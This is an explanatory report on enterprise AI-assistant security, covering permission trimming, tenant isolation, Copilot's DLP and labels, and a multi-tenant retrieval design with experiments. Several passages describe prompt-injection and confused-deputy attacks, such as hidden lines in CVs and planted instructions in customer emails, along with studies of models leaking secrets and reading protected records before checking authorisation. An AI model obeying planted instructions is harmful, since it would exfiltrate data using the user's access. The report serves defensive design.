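# Security architecture for AI assistants inside enterprise platforms: authorisation, context boundaries and prompt isolation

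## How an enterprise assistant answers a question, and where information can leak

An enterprise AI assistant is a language model built into the software where a company keeps its email, files, customer records and workflows. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs inside applications such as Word and PowerPoint, is a well-known example. When an employee types a question, the software searches the company's data for relevant material, and the model writes an answer from the results. Many assistants can also act on the company's systems, for instance by updating a customer account or submitting a payment.

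An enterprise assistant's search can reach far more information than any one person in the company should see. The assistant's security architecture is the set of controls that determine whose permissions apply to a request, which material reaches the model, which text the model may treat as instructions, and who can read or change the conversation afterwards. Several of these controls are much older than language models, but they protect an assistant only if they act at the right step between the question and the answer.

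### Who may read what

Authorisation is the decision whether a user may read an item or perform an action. Companies often record it on the document, in an access control list (ACL) that names the people and groups who may open it. Listing people one at a time becomes unworkable in a large firm, so administrators use role-based access control, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a model in which permitted actions belong to roles instead of individuals. A new HR employee receives the HR role's permissions, and one role can inherit permissions from another.

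Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses rules to decide whether to allow a request. In the NIST guide by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), the rules may refer to attributes of the user, the item, the requested operation and sometimes the surrounding conditions. For example, a rule might let account managers read a customer file only if they work in that customer's region and are using a company laptop.

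Data must also stay separate between organisations. Cloud providers serve many customers from the same machines, and each customer, called a tenant, must have its data kept apart from everyone else's. Microsoft automatically creates a tenant for every organisation that subscribes to Microsoft 365. A business unit with its own confidential data can also be a tenant within a large company.

### Two employees and five documents

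Take an invented company in which Ines works in HR and Tom works in sales. The assistant's search covers five documents.

| Document | Contents | ACL | Ines may open it | Tom may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay policy | General rules on pay | All employees | Yes | Yes |
| Salary review | Next year's pay rises, name by name | HR | Yes | No |
| Commission plan | How sales staff earn bonuses | HR and Sales | Yes | Yes |
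| Restructuring notes | Jobs the company may cut | All employees, by mistake | Yes | Yes |
| Customer email | A message from an outside buyer | Tom | No | Yes |

The restructuring notes are an example of oversharing. Their owner meant only HR to see them but set the permissions too broadly, so Tom is authorised to read them even though the owner did not want him to.

Tom asks the assistant how the company decides on pay rises. The question is reasonable and the pay policy answers it, but the document closest in meaning to his question is the salary review.

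### From sign-in to search

Tom first signs in, usually with a password and a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. Every later permission check relies on this step. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) presents a design for assistants that serve several tenants at once. Its guarantees hold only if the sign-in service matches each user to the right tenant, which is one of the paper's stated assumptions.

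The question then goes to the orchestrator, an ordinary program that calls the search, assembles the text for the model, calls the model and handles the output. Microsoft says the orchestrator in Copilot Chat also coordinates safety checks and logs the interaction for audit.

A model's training data does not normally include a company's private files, so most enterprise assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a document store for text relevant to the question and give the model that text along with the question. Beforehand, software splits the documents into passages, and a separate model, called an encoder, turns each passage into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When Tom asks his question, the encoder turns it into an embedding too, and the search returns the passages with the closest embeddings.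 A search that returns the k closest matches is called a top-k search.

Suppose the five documents score as follows for closeness to Tom's question, on an invented scale from 0 to 1: salary review 0.91, pay policy 0.86, commission plan 0.74, restructuring notes 0.58, customer email 0.12. With k set to 3, the search returns the salary review, the pay policy and the commission plan.

That calculation compares only pieces of text, not who is asking, so Ines would get the same five scores as Tom for the same words. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that this kind of search determines whether a document is relevant, but not whether the person asking has any right to it. If anything, a question about pay ranks confidential pay files higher, because they are about pay.

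*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a study of stored memory for assistants, found that when the search ignored permissions, 82% of 100,000 assembled contexts contained at least one item that the study's rules forbade. Two designs that applied permissions before ranking produced 200,000 contexts with no forbidden items. The absence of forbidden items follows from how the designs work, but the 82% depends on the mix of test data, so another company's figure could be much lower or higher.

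The remedy is permission trimming, which removes documents the user may not open from the search results, so that the model receives only documents that are both relevant to the question and open to the user. Trimming takes the salary review out of Tom's results. If the software trims after picking the top three documents, two remain. If it searches only the documents Tom may open, the restructuring notes take third place, and Tom receives a list of jobs that may disappear. This happens even though the software follows every ACL correctly, because trimming also enforces permissions that were set by mistake.

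The embedding store also needs protection, because anyone who can read it can use software to convert the embeddings back into most of the original text (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Early releases of several vector databases had no authentication.

### From context to stored conversation

The orchestrator now builds the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer, including the developer's instructions, Tom's question, the retrieved passages, any tool results and the earlier turns of the conversation. The context boundary is the rule that determines which items may enter the context, and it is enforced outside the model.

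The model reads the context and produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a lookup of Tom's commission in the payroll system. A program, not the model, performs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Arceo and Narsing describe this as a loop that ends when the model produces a step without a tool call. Each pass can bring in new material, so a boundary that covers only the first search leaves later passes unprotected.

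The identity used for the tool call matters just as much. With delegated authority, the lookup runs with Tom's permissions, so the payroll system returns only what Tom could see by opening it directly. Many systems instead give the assistant a service account, which is its own login with wide access. The payroll system then receives a request from a trusted program, and nothing in it shows that the request was made for Tom.

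The software may process the answer further before displaying it. Microsoft says that in Copilot this stage includes more data lookups, along with security, compliance and privacy reviews. This stage can catch some mistakes, but by then the model has already used the material it was given.

Finally, the system stores the exchange. Conversation state is everything it keeps between turns or sessions: chat history, summaries, cached tool results and long-term memory. Suppose Tom's assistant summarises the restructuring notes on Monday, and on Tuesday their owner corrects the mistake in the ACL. Tom can no longer open the file, but the summary is still in the chat, and the system sends it back to the model with his next question there. Arceo and Narsing call this context accumulation and attribute it to systems carrying text forward without rechecking permissions at each turn.

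### Why a model cannot be trusted with a secret

If the salary review is let into the context with an instruction not to disclose it, the model still computes every word of its answer from the whole context, including the review. The model might well refuse if Tom asked outright for a colleague's salary, but the review could still affect its answers to other questions.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a harmless secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given that word. The word never appeared in any story, but the second model chose correctly in up to 79% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, because the secret had shaped the setting and imagery. Better models are unlikely to solve the problem, because in two model families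 the smallest versions leaked little or nothing, while the larger ones reached 83 to 84%. Short jokes leaked nothing, which suggests that a brief factual answer about pay policy would reveal less of a secret than a story does. However, in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders can sometimes infer a secret from a model's ordinary answers even when the model refuses to state it.

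The model may also lack the facts it needs to make the decision. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of four related open-source programs that connect models to chat channels and tools. None passed the model a stable user identifier or a list of what the user may do. Without that information, a model cannot reliably tell Tom's requests from Ines's.

For these reasons Arceo and Narsing treat the model as untrusted. Their design assumes that the model may leak anything in its context, so the software must enforce separation before it builds the context. This assumption is cautious, since models often refuse correctly, but it avoids having to estimate how often they do.

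### Borrowed authority and planted instructions

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its wide access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using. An assistant with a service account is in the same position when it fetches the salary review for Tom.

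Information can leak without malice, since an honest employee may ask for something the circumstances do not allow, as Zhao and Lin (2026) stress in *DEPUTYBENCH*. They tested 11 model configurations on business requests that were permitted in one version of a simulated company and forbidden in another. In the forbidden versions, 78.3% of the violations were reads of protected records before the model had established that it was allowed to read them. Even if the model then correctly refused the request, the protected record would already be in its context.

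Prompt injection is text in an email, document or web page that the model treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV asking for approval. The attack is called indirect because the candidate never touches the assistant. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by making the database engine handle instructions and data separately. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that any fix will be complete.

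In the invented company, the danger lies in the customer email. Permission trimming lets it through because Tom is entitled to read it. If the email contains planted instructions and the model follows them, the model uses Tom's access to benefit a stranger. The likely aim is exfiltration, the transfer of data to an outsider who has no right to it, and attacks such as EchoLeak have shown that this works against commercial products. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to companies already working hard to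 stop it.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

An assistant's designers have to protect four things: the user's authorisation, the context boundary, the separation of instructions from data, and the conversation state. The user's authorisation has to accompany the request into every search and tool call. Separating instructions from data is part of prompt isolation, which also covers keeping one user's prompts apart from another's. The conversation state can last longer than the permissions under which the system collected it.

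Different people put these at risk. A curious employee has a valid login and doesn't need to bypass any barrier. Before the company had an assistant, Tom would have had to stumble on the restructuring notes in a shared folder, but now a question about the company's plans may bring them up. The main defence is to correct the ACLs. An outside attacker has no login and has to get text in front of the model, as the buyer's email could do, so the main defence is to separate instructions from data. Another tenant has a valid login to the same service and tries to make the search reach another company's documents. Arceo and Narsing plan for both that tenant and a compromised client, which is a tampered application on the user's side that skips the checks it should perform.

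Information can also leak without an attacker. Mouzouni (2026), in *Context Kubernetes*, built a prototype that delivers company documents to AI agents according to their roles. In its first evaluation, the prototype sent HR and finance content to a sales agent in most queries. The permission engine worked correctly, but the connectors, the components that import files, had labelled every file with their own roles instead of the roles from its source. Every permission check therefore passed, and a log of the checks would have shown nothing wrong. Mouzouni found the leak by looking at what the agent received. The test used only eight synthetic documents, so the frequency of the leaks means little for a real company.

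## Microsoft 365 Copilot: answering with the user's own permissions

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's data with the user's delegated authority. Microsoft says every prompt runs in the security context of the person who entered it, so an answer can include an item's contents only if that person already has permission to open it.

When Tom, the sales employee in the invented company, asks how the company decides on pay rises, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph and the semantic index. Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs reach a company's email, files, chats and calendars, and the semantic index finds material by meaning. According to Microsoft, both return only what the user has permission to access. Permission trimming therefore keeps the salary review out of Tom's answer, while Ines in HR can ask the same question and get an answer that draws on it. Under the same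 rule, Copilot can use the restructuring notes in its answers to Tom, because their owner shared them with everyone by mistake.

### Oversharing was safer when files were hard to find

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes a comedy sketch in which an employee asks Copilot to help with her goals for the quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring file and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Fortune that his firm had seen many cases in which AI agents revealed important information to staff who should not have had it. Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, and his remark does not show how common the problem is.

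The excess access usually has ordinary causes. John mentions sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. Employees could always have found these files, but it might have taken days of opening folders, and most people didn't bother. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that this effort would deter overly curious employees, but fatigue and frustration don't limit software. With Copilot, an employee can come across a secret without looking for it, even when every control works as Microsoft designed it.

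Many companies have held back Copilot for this reason. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of security leaders, which found that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled a deployment over the risk to confidential data. Of those organisations, 73% feared that AI would bring up confidential internal information, or about half of all respondents. Palmer doesn't give the number of respondents or explain how CoreView chose them, and CoreView gains from worry about permissions because it sells software for managing Microsoft 365. The survey also counts delayed and cancelled deployments, which don't necessarily mean that a company has suffered a leak.

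### Who has to clean up the permissions

Microsoft makes customers responsible for eliminating oversharing by making sure that files, folders, teams and email have the correct permissions. A good argument for this is that Microsoft can see that every employee has access to the restructuring notes, but only someone at the company knows that giving them access was a mistake.

Microsoft does supply tools for the job, most of them for SharePoint, its system for shared files and internal sites:

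- **Access reports** point administrators to sites that may hold overshared or sensitive content.
- **Restricted SharePoint Search** limits Copilot and company-wide search to a list of approved sites. Microsoft intends it as a temporary measure while the company reviews its permissions, and it is off by default.
- **Restricted Content Discovery** hides a site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing anyone's permissions. Tom could still open the restructuring notes from an old link, but he would be back to having to stumble on them.
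- **Restricted access control** limits a site to the members of one group, even if other people had permission or a link before. This is the only tool of the four that would actually stop Tom from reading the notes.

Bargury's point about effort is also a reply to Microsoft's position. If companies set their permissions when obscurity hid the mistakes, Copilot raises the risk without anyone changing an ACL, and it seems a little convenient to call the result a customer's housekeeping problem. Simon Azzopardi, CoreView's chief executive, blames "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up" and says that the risk was always there but AI has made it urgent. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the permissions need fixing, but they disagree about what should happen until then. The default settings matter here because a company that switches Copilot on without preparation gives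 it the full reach of every old sharing link on the first day.

### Permissions that go out of date

If a company builds its own assistant on a separate search index, the assistant can apply the wrong permissions to a document even when the document's ACL in SharePoint is correct, because the index doesn't contain SharePoint's permissions unless someone copies them into it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how Microsoft engineers copied them for a customer that wanted briefings for different groups of staff, drawn from highly sensitive documents.

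The ingestion program, which loads documents into the index, first queries Microsoft Graph for who may open each one. SharePoint permissions can pass down from a site to its folders and files, so the program works out the final list once and stores it with the text, in separate fields for permitted users and groups. It records permanent IDs because names and email addresses can change. When someone asks a question, the search filters results by that person's ID and group memberships before returning them. The ingestion program can read only the sites that an administrator has explicitly opened to it, which limits the damage if an attacker takes it over.

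The weak point is the time between runs of that program. Suppose it runs every Friday. On Monday, HR withdraws the commission plan for redrafting and removes the Sales group from its ACL. Tom can no longer open the plan in SharePoint, but the index still lists Sales. When he asks about his bonus on Wednesday, the filter lets the plan through and the assistant quotes it. On Friday the program copies the new ACL to the index, and the filter then blocks the plan. Someone who gained access on Monday would also have to wait until Friday to get answers from the plan, which is inconvenient but exposes nothing.

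The result depends on how Tom loses his access. If HR had not changed the ACL but Tom had moved out of the Sales group, the filter could have reflected the change immediately, because the index stores the group and not its members. That only works if the application looks up his group memberships for each question.

The engineers suggest refreshing sensitive material more often, or having SharePoint send a notification that triggers a new copy whenever permissions change. Their customer accepted a limited delay. The alternative is to check the current permissions in SharePoint each time someone asks a question.

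| | Checking permissions live | Copying permissions into the index |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after someone loses access | Almost none | Up to the time between two refreshes |
| Cost | A lookup for every candidate document, on every question | A lookup for every document at each refresh, then fast filtering |
| Typical failure | SharePoint is slow or unavailable, so the assistant can't answer | The search works normally but follows an old list |

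A failed live check is usually obvious, provided the software treats "no reply" as "no access", whereas an out-of-date copy of the permissions produces no error. But if the software searches everything before checking each result live, forbidden text has already reached the application, which the engineers list among the mistakes to avoid. A sensible combination is to filter on the copied permissions first and then check the few remaining documents live before they enter the context, which takes three lookups for a search that returns three documents.

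### Labels, encryption and DLP rules

Permissions determine who can open an item. A company may also want to keep Copilot away from items that the user can open, for instance so that a summary of the salary review doesn't end up in somebody's slides. Microsoft's data-protection product, Purview, offers sensitivity labels for this, which are tags such as Internal or Highly Confidential that a person or a program attaches to a file or email.

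A confidentiality label alone doesn't keep Copilot out of a file. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be marked Highly Confidential while no Copilot rule acts on the label. Blocking Copilot takes a separate control, and there are several options.

One is encryption, which a label can apply to a file along with usage rights for each reader. The VIEW right lets a person read the text, and EXTRACT lets them copy it. Microsoft in effect treats a summary as a form of copying, so Copilot needs the user to have both rights. If Ines has VIEW but not EXTRACT for the salary review, Copilot won't summarise it, but may give her a link so she can read it herself. It is easy to grant EXTRACT by accident, because Editor, the permission level Purview selects by default for an encrypting label, includes it. The email option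 Encrypt-Only also includes it, but Do Not Forward does not.

As an exception, Copilot Chat can return a document's text to a user who has VIEW but not EXTRACT if someone encrypted the document separately from its label. For a company's most sensitive files, Microsoft offers Double Key Encryption, in which the customer holds one of the two keys. Copilot can't read files encrypted this way.

An administrator can also set a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule that makes Copilot leave the contents of items with chosen labels out of its answers. Bertram stresses that such a rule neither gives nor removes access. With a rule for Confidential items in place, Ines can still open, copy and forward the salary review, but Copilot won't use its contents to answer her.

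DLP rules for labelled files first covered only those stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, and Microsoft (2026) had marked it as launched by 17 July. According to documentation from that spring, the rules covered emails only if they were sent on or after 1 January 2025, and didn't cover calendar invitations.

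New or changed rules also take time to reach Copilot. Microsoft allows up to four hours, but Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found much longer waits when testing newer kinds of rule, including one that stops Copilot from using email from outside the company. An administrator who tests a rule an hour after creating it may wrongly conclude that it is broken or, worse, not test it again.

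Finally, a setting on the label can stop Office applications from sending a document's contents to Microsoft for analysis. Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reports that since October the setting has covered every content-analysis feature in supported versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that it applies automatically to existing labels. The table below compares the four methods, mostly following Bertram.

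| Method | Where it keeps Copilot from using the contents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without EXTRACT | Almost everywhere | People can't copy the text either |
| Double Key Encryption | Everywhere | The company has to run its own key service |
| DLP rule for Copilot | In Copilot only | Needs labels on the files and a premium licence |
| Label setting that blocks content analysis | In Office applications, but not in Teams or Copilot Chat | Also turns off text prediction and label suggestions |

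Bertram notes that a company on Microsoft's mid-range E3 plan can buy Copilot but cannot use DLP rules for labelled files unless it pays for an add-on.

### The confidential-email fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in companies that had correctly set up data loss prevention (DLP) rules to stop it from processing them. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes the failure, drawing on Microsoft's service notice CW1226324. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

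Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The notice dates from 3 February. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by 24 February, so some customers may have had the fault for three weeks or more after the first report. TechInformed noted that the public incident record did not include the defect's start date, the number of customers affected or the number of emails Copilot processed.

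Microsoft told the BBC, in a statement GMX also carried, that the fault had not given anyone access to information "they weren't already authorised to see". The emails came from the user's own folders, which supports this claim. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that a sent message often has the earlier thread below it, so Copilot presumably read incoming mail as well, but the user would normally have received that mail too.

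TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that Microsoft defended the user's right to read the mail, which nobody had doubted, when the issue was that the customer's rules prohibited the AI from processing it. Microsoft is right that authorisation held, since each user saw only their own mail, but the context boundary failed because text that the customer had excluded reached the model. Microsoft's further claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because the settings, though still in place, had no effect on two folders.

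The blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so checking that folder seems an obvious test to run before release. Customers could hardly have found the fault by reviewing their configuration, which was correct. They would have had to send a labelled message about an invented project and ask Copilot about the project. The blog ran this test after hearing of the problem, but by then the fix had arrived, and Copilot withheld the message's contents.

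### What a working label still misses

In that test, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the contents because of their sensitivity. The rule had worked, but anyone asking would still have learned that confidential correspondence about the project existed.

Titles and links cause a similar problem. According to Microsoft's documentation, an item barred by a DLP rule can still appear among the citations in an answer. Suppose the owner of the restructuring notes labels them Confidential, a label covered by a DLP rule, but forgets to correct the ACL. When Tom asks about next year's plans, Copilot leaves the contents out of its answer, but it may show him a link and the title, which tells him a good deal. If he clicks the link, the file opens, because the DLP rule restricts only Copilot and the ACL still gives Tom access.

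DLP also doesn't scan files that a user attaches to a prompt, because the prompt check covers only typed text. Ines could save the salary review to her laptop, attach it and ask for a summary. A DLP rule is therefore better at preventing accidents than at stopping an employee who is determined to use Copilot on a particular file.

Labels also don't cover some kinds of content. An administrator can label a whole team or site, but the items inside don't inherit that label. If Copilot summarises messages from a team marked Confidential, the summary won't show the label. Labels on Teams chats have no effect in Copilot either. A label on a meeting invitation covers the body of the invitation but not the date, time or recipients, so Copilot Chat can list a confidential meeting without treating it as confidential. Copilot Chat also doesn't recognise labels on data brought in from outside Microsoft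 365 through plugins and connectors.

All these controls also check only the access of the person who asks, so an answer posted in a shared channel may reach colleagues who cannot open the source.

### Labels on the files that Copilot writes

A summary can be as sensitive as the document behind it. If Ines asks Copilot to turn the salary review into a briefing, the new file contains the same pay rises but starts without a label of its own. Microsoft's solution is for the new file to inherit the highest-ranking label among its sources, so a report based on nine public documents and one Highly Confidential document becomes Highly Confidential.

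Copilot in Word has supported sensitivity label inheritance since early 2024. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, explains that the release of 1 July 2026 extended it to files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates itself, which previously did not receive labels automatically. Kusenberg tested this with invented material about a company takeover. After Copilot marked the conversation Highly Confidential, Kusenberg asked for a Word report without using the label menu, and the finished document carried the same label. Copilot also stated in the chat that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg rightly disregards this as model-written text and relies on the label displayed in Word. This single demonstration shows that the feature can work, but not how reliably.

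A new file inherits its label from its sources, regardless of what the file contains. This errs on the side of caution when a sensitive source contributes only a harmless sentence. But a file drawn only from unlabelled sources, such as a briefing based on the restructuring notes, inherits no label.

Copilot sometimes can't apply an inherited label. One cause, according to Microsoft, is that the administrator hasn't made the label available to the user. When this happens while Copilot is adding text to an existing document, it doesn't add the text. When it happens while Copilot is generating a new file, the user gets a notification and is supposed to classify the file before storing or sharing it. Blocking the text is safer because it doesn't rely on the user reading a notification.

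### Sensitive files that nobody has labelled

Labels protect only files that someone has labelled, and the files that cause trouble are often old and forgotten. Purview can also recognise sensitive content without a label, by looking for patterns such as card or passport numbers. In DLP for Copilot, however, Microsoft's documentation describes this check only for blocking prompts whose text contains such data, so it doesn't stop Copilot from reading an unlabelled spreadsheet full of card numbers.

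Microsoft plans to close part of this gap, beginning with Cowork, an agent in the Copilot family. In September, Microsoft (2026) listed DLP for Cowork as in development, with rules for labelled sources and for sensitive prompts. Hoitingh's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) lists the extension to Cowork among the November updates. Next, a new control would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has already classified them as sensitive, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). Microsoft estimates that both the preview and the general release will come in January 2027.

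The control should help most with content that follows a pattern, such as card or passport numbers. A list of possible job cuts contains neither. Unless the company has configured Purview to recognise such documents, the restructuring notes could pass this check too, and Tom will be able to read them until somebody corrects the ACL.

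## Many customers on one system: retrieval that checks tenant and permission

Microsoft 365 Copilot applies permissions among the employees of one company. A software firm that runs one assistant for many companies also has to keep each customer's documents separate, preferably without buying separate machines for each customer. OGX, an open-source server formerly called Llama Stack, is designed for this situation. Developers build assistants on it, and it handles search, tool calls and stored conversations. Red Hat's *Overview of OGX* describes its role in OpenShift AI, the company's platform for running AI models. Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat presented the architecture and six experiments in May 2026.

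### Two tests for every document

A search that ranks documents only by relevance leaves what Arceo and Narsing call the relevance–authorisation gap. To close it, they require the search to apply two tests. When user u asks question q, the search may return document d only if

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

where θ is the minimum relevance score and P is the access policy.

With θ at 0.5, Tom's earlier question about pay rises retrieves only the pay policy, which scores 0.86 and which Tom may read. The salary review scores 0.91, but the access policy denies it to Tom. The customer email belongs to Tom but scores only 0.12. If Tom's company shared the system with a rival whose own pay policy scored 0.95, the access policy would deny Tom that document too. A single condition can therefore enforce both the boundary between companies and the permissions inside each one.

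In OGX, P is a set of ABAC rules. By default, they allow access only to an item's owner and to anyone whose roles, teams, projects or namespaces match the item's. (A namespace is a separate area on a shared cluster of machines.) OGX takes these attributes from the company's existing sign-in system, so developers don't have to write tenant names into their applications.

### Three layers and a loop on the server

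The first layer is ingestion. When a document enters the store, OGX tags it with its tenant's attributes, and every passage cut from the document inherits the tags.

The second layer is the search. OGX first checks whether the user may use the document collection. If not, it refuses the request without calling the model. Otherwise it runs the search, sending the tenant filter to the database if the database can filter during a search. It then checks the returned passages, even if the database has already filtered them.

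The third layer is the model, which all tenants share. Sharing is acceptable because each request gets its own context, and the first two layers are supposed to keep forbidden passages out of it.

OGX also runs the loop of model calls and tool calls on the server. Many frameworks run this loop in the client, the application on the customer's side, where a tampered copy could skip the search filter, call a tool it shouldn't or alter the conversation. In OGX, the client chooses what to ask, and the server controls how the search and tools run. The server passes the user's authorisation to each tool and keeps each tenant's earlier turns separate.

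Server-side control makes answers slower and gives developers less freedom. Arceo and Narsing expect many companies to combine the two approaches, with the server enforcing permissions and the client running the parts that need to be fast. Some tools have to run on the client, and OGX can label these but can't control what they do.

### What the guarantee depends on

Besides the malicious tenant and the tampered client, Arceo and Narsing plan for a faulty tool that mixes one tenant's data into another's results. They say that no forbidden document will reach a user, whatever the question, provided four assumptions hold:

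- The sign-in service matches every user to the right tenant.
- Nobody can change a document's ownership tags after ingestion.
- The model may leak anything it receives.
- The database faithfully applies the filters it is given.

If the model turns out not to leak data, security does not suffer. The other three assumptions must hold, and the check cannot detect when they don't. If an import program attaches the wrong tags, as in Mouzouni's prototype, OGX will enforce them.

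### The six experiments

The main tests used three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in subject. Arceo and Narsing compared four set-ups, with the loop on the client or the server and the permission check on or off. They tested each set-up with 300 permitted questions, 300 probes in which a user asked for another tenant's documents, and 90 probes that contained a prompt injection. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the answers.

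| Experiment | Check off | Check on |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that returned another tenant's data | 98–100% | 0% |
| Injection probes that did so | 80% (client loop), 62% (server loop) | 0% |
| Average time to answer | 4.2 s (client), 7.6 s (server) | 3.9 s (client), 6.9 s (server) |
| Answers per second with 25 requests at once | 5.4 (client), 2.2 (server) | 4.2 (client), 2.6 (server) |
| Ranking of the first relevant result (1 is perfect) | 0.70 | 1.00 |
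| Recall with filtering after the search, as the store grows from 100 to 50,000 passages | Not applicable | Falls from 100% to 0.2% |

The zeros are expected if the design's assumptions hold, and they show that the code worked as intended in a few hundred attempts. The test used a mock sign-in service that mapped tokens to tenants directly. The 98–100% depends heavily on the choice of questions, because a search that ignores permissions will return engineering documents to a finance user who asks for them. In a separate benchmark with artificial embeddings, 52% of queries leaked without the check.

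The client loop also leaked nothing with the check on. Arceo and Narsing argue that the server should still run the loop, because a tampered client could call an unprotected search instead. If a company removed the unprotected search, the location of the loop would matter less for documents, but it would still matter for tools and stored turns.

In the injection tests, the malicious tenant put the instruction in its own question, for example by claiming to have a different role. The filter doesn't use the wording of the question, so such claims don't affect it. With the check off, these probes leaked data less often than plain questions, presumably because the extra wording made a poorer search query. The experiment didn't cover instructions planted in a document that the user is allowed to read, such as Tom's customer email. OGX's filter would let such a document through.

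The permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, of which 14 went on contacting the sign-in service and less than one on evaluating the policy. The set-ups with the check on answered faster on average, but that reflects variation in OpenAI's response times. Running the loop on the server added much more time, about three seconds per answer, although users would notice the delay less if the answer appeared word by word.

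Arceo and Narsing conclude that the check doesn't reduce throughput, though their results are mixed. At 25 simultaneous requests, the client loop dropped from 5.4 to 4.2 answers per second with the check on, while the server loop improved slightly. Both changes look like noise. Arceo and Narsing also conclude that throughput grows linearly with the number of simultaneous requests, but in the fastest set-up, 25 times as many requests produced only about 11 times as many answers per second.

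They also report that the check more than doubled precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, from 0.200 to 0.433. Precision probably rose because the check deleted other tenants' passages, so that the one relevant passage made up a larger share of a shorter list, rather than because the search found better passages. Recall was perfect with or without the check, and a separate index for each tenant also scored 0.200, the score for one relevant passage in a list of five. The improvement in ranking is real, because other tenants' documents no longer sat above the right one.

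### Why filtering afterwards loses results

The fall in recall to 0.2% is the most important practical result in the paper. It occurred with sqlite-vec, a small database that can't apply a tenant filter during the search, so OGX had to filter the results afterwards.

Suppose Tom's company shares a document store with many others, and Tom asks how to claim travel expenses. Most companies have similar expenses policies, so other companies' documents take many of the top ranks. The ranks missing from the table belong to those documents.

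| Rank in the whole store | Document | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expenses policy | Company B |
| 2 | Travel rules | Company C |
| 3 | Expenses policy | Tom's company |
| 4 | Expenses policy | Company D |
| 5 | Guide to claims | Company B |
| 9 | Company card rules | Tom's company |
| 14 | Travel booking guide | Tom's company |
| 31 | Mileage rates | Tom's company |
| 60 | Rules on client dinners | Tom's company |

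With k = 5, software that filters after the search takes the first five documents, deletes four and leaves Tom with one. Software that filters inside the search skips the other companies' documents until it has five that Tom may read, at ranks 3, 9, 14, 31 and 60. Tom would get fewer only if his company had fewer. Neither method leaks anything, but if the software filters after the search, the assistant could wrongly tell Tom that his company has no rules on mileage.

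Fetching extra results helps a little. OGX's test fetched five times as many results as it needed. Doing the same here would mean fetching the top 25, which include three of Tom's documents. But if Tom's company owned one document in 500 and the matches were spread evenly, only about one search in 20 would return any of its documents in the top 25.

A large database often links each embedding to its close neighbours and follows the links towards the best match, so that it doesn't have to compare the question with every embedding. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) explains that if filtering inside the search limits it to a few permitted items, the links between them can be sparse or broken, and the search can fail. In that case it is better to list the permitted items first and compare the question with each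 of them. According to *RACORN* (2026), this method beats the alternatives when less than about half a percent of the store passes the filter and the list is already available. But for a user who may read nearly everything, it amounts to scanning the whole store, as *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out. The best method therefore depends on how much of the store the user may read, and a service with one huge customer and hundreds of small ones may need more than one method.

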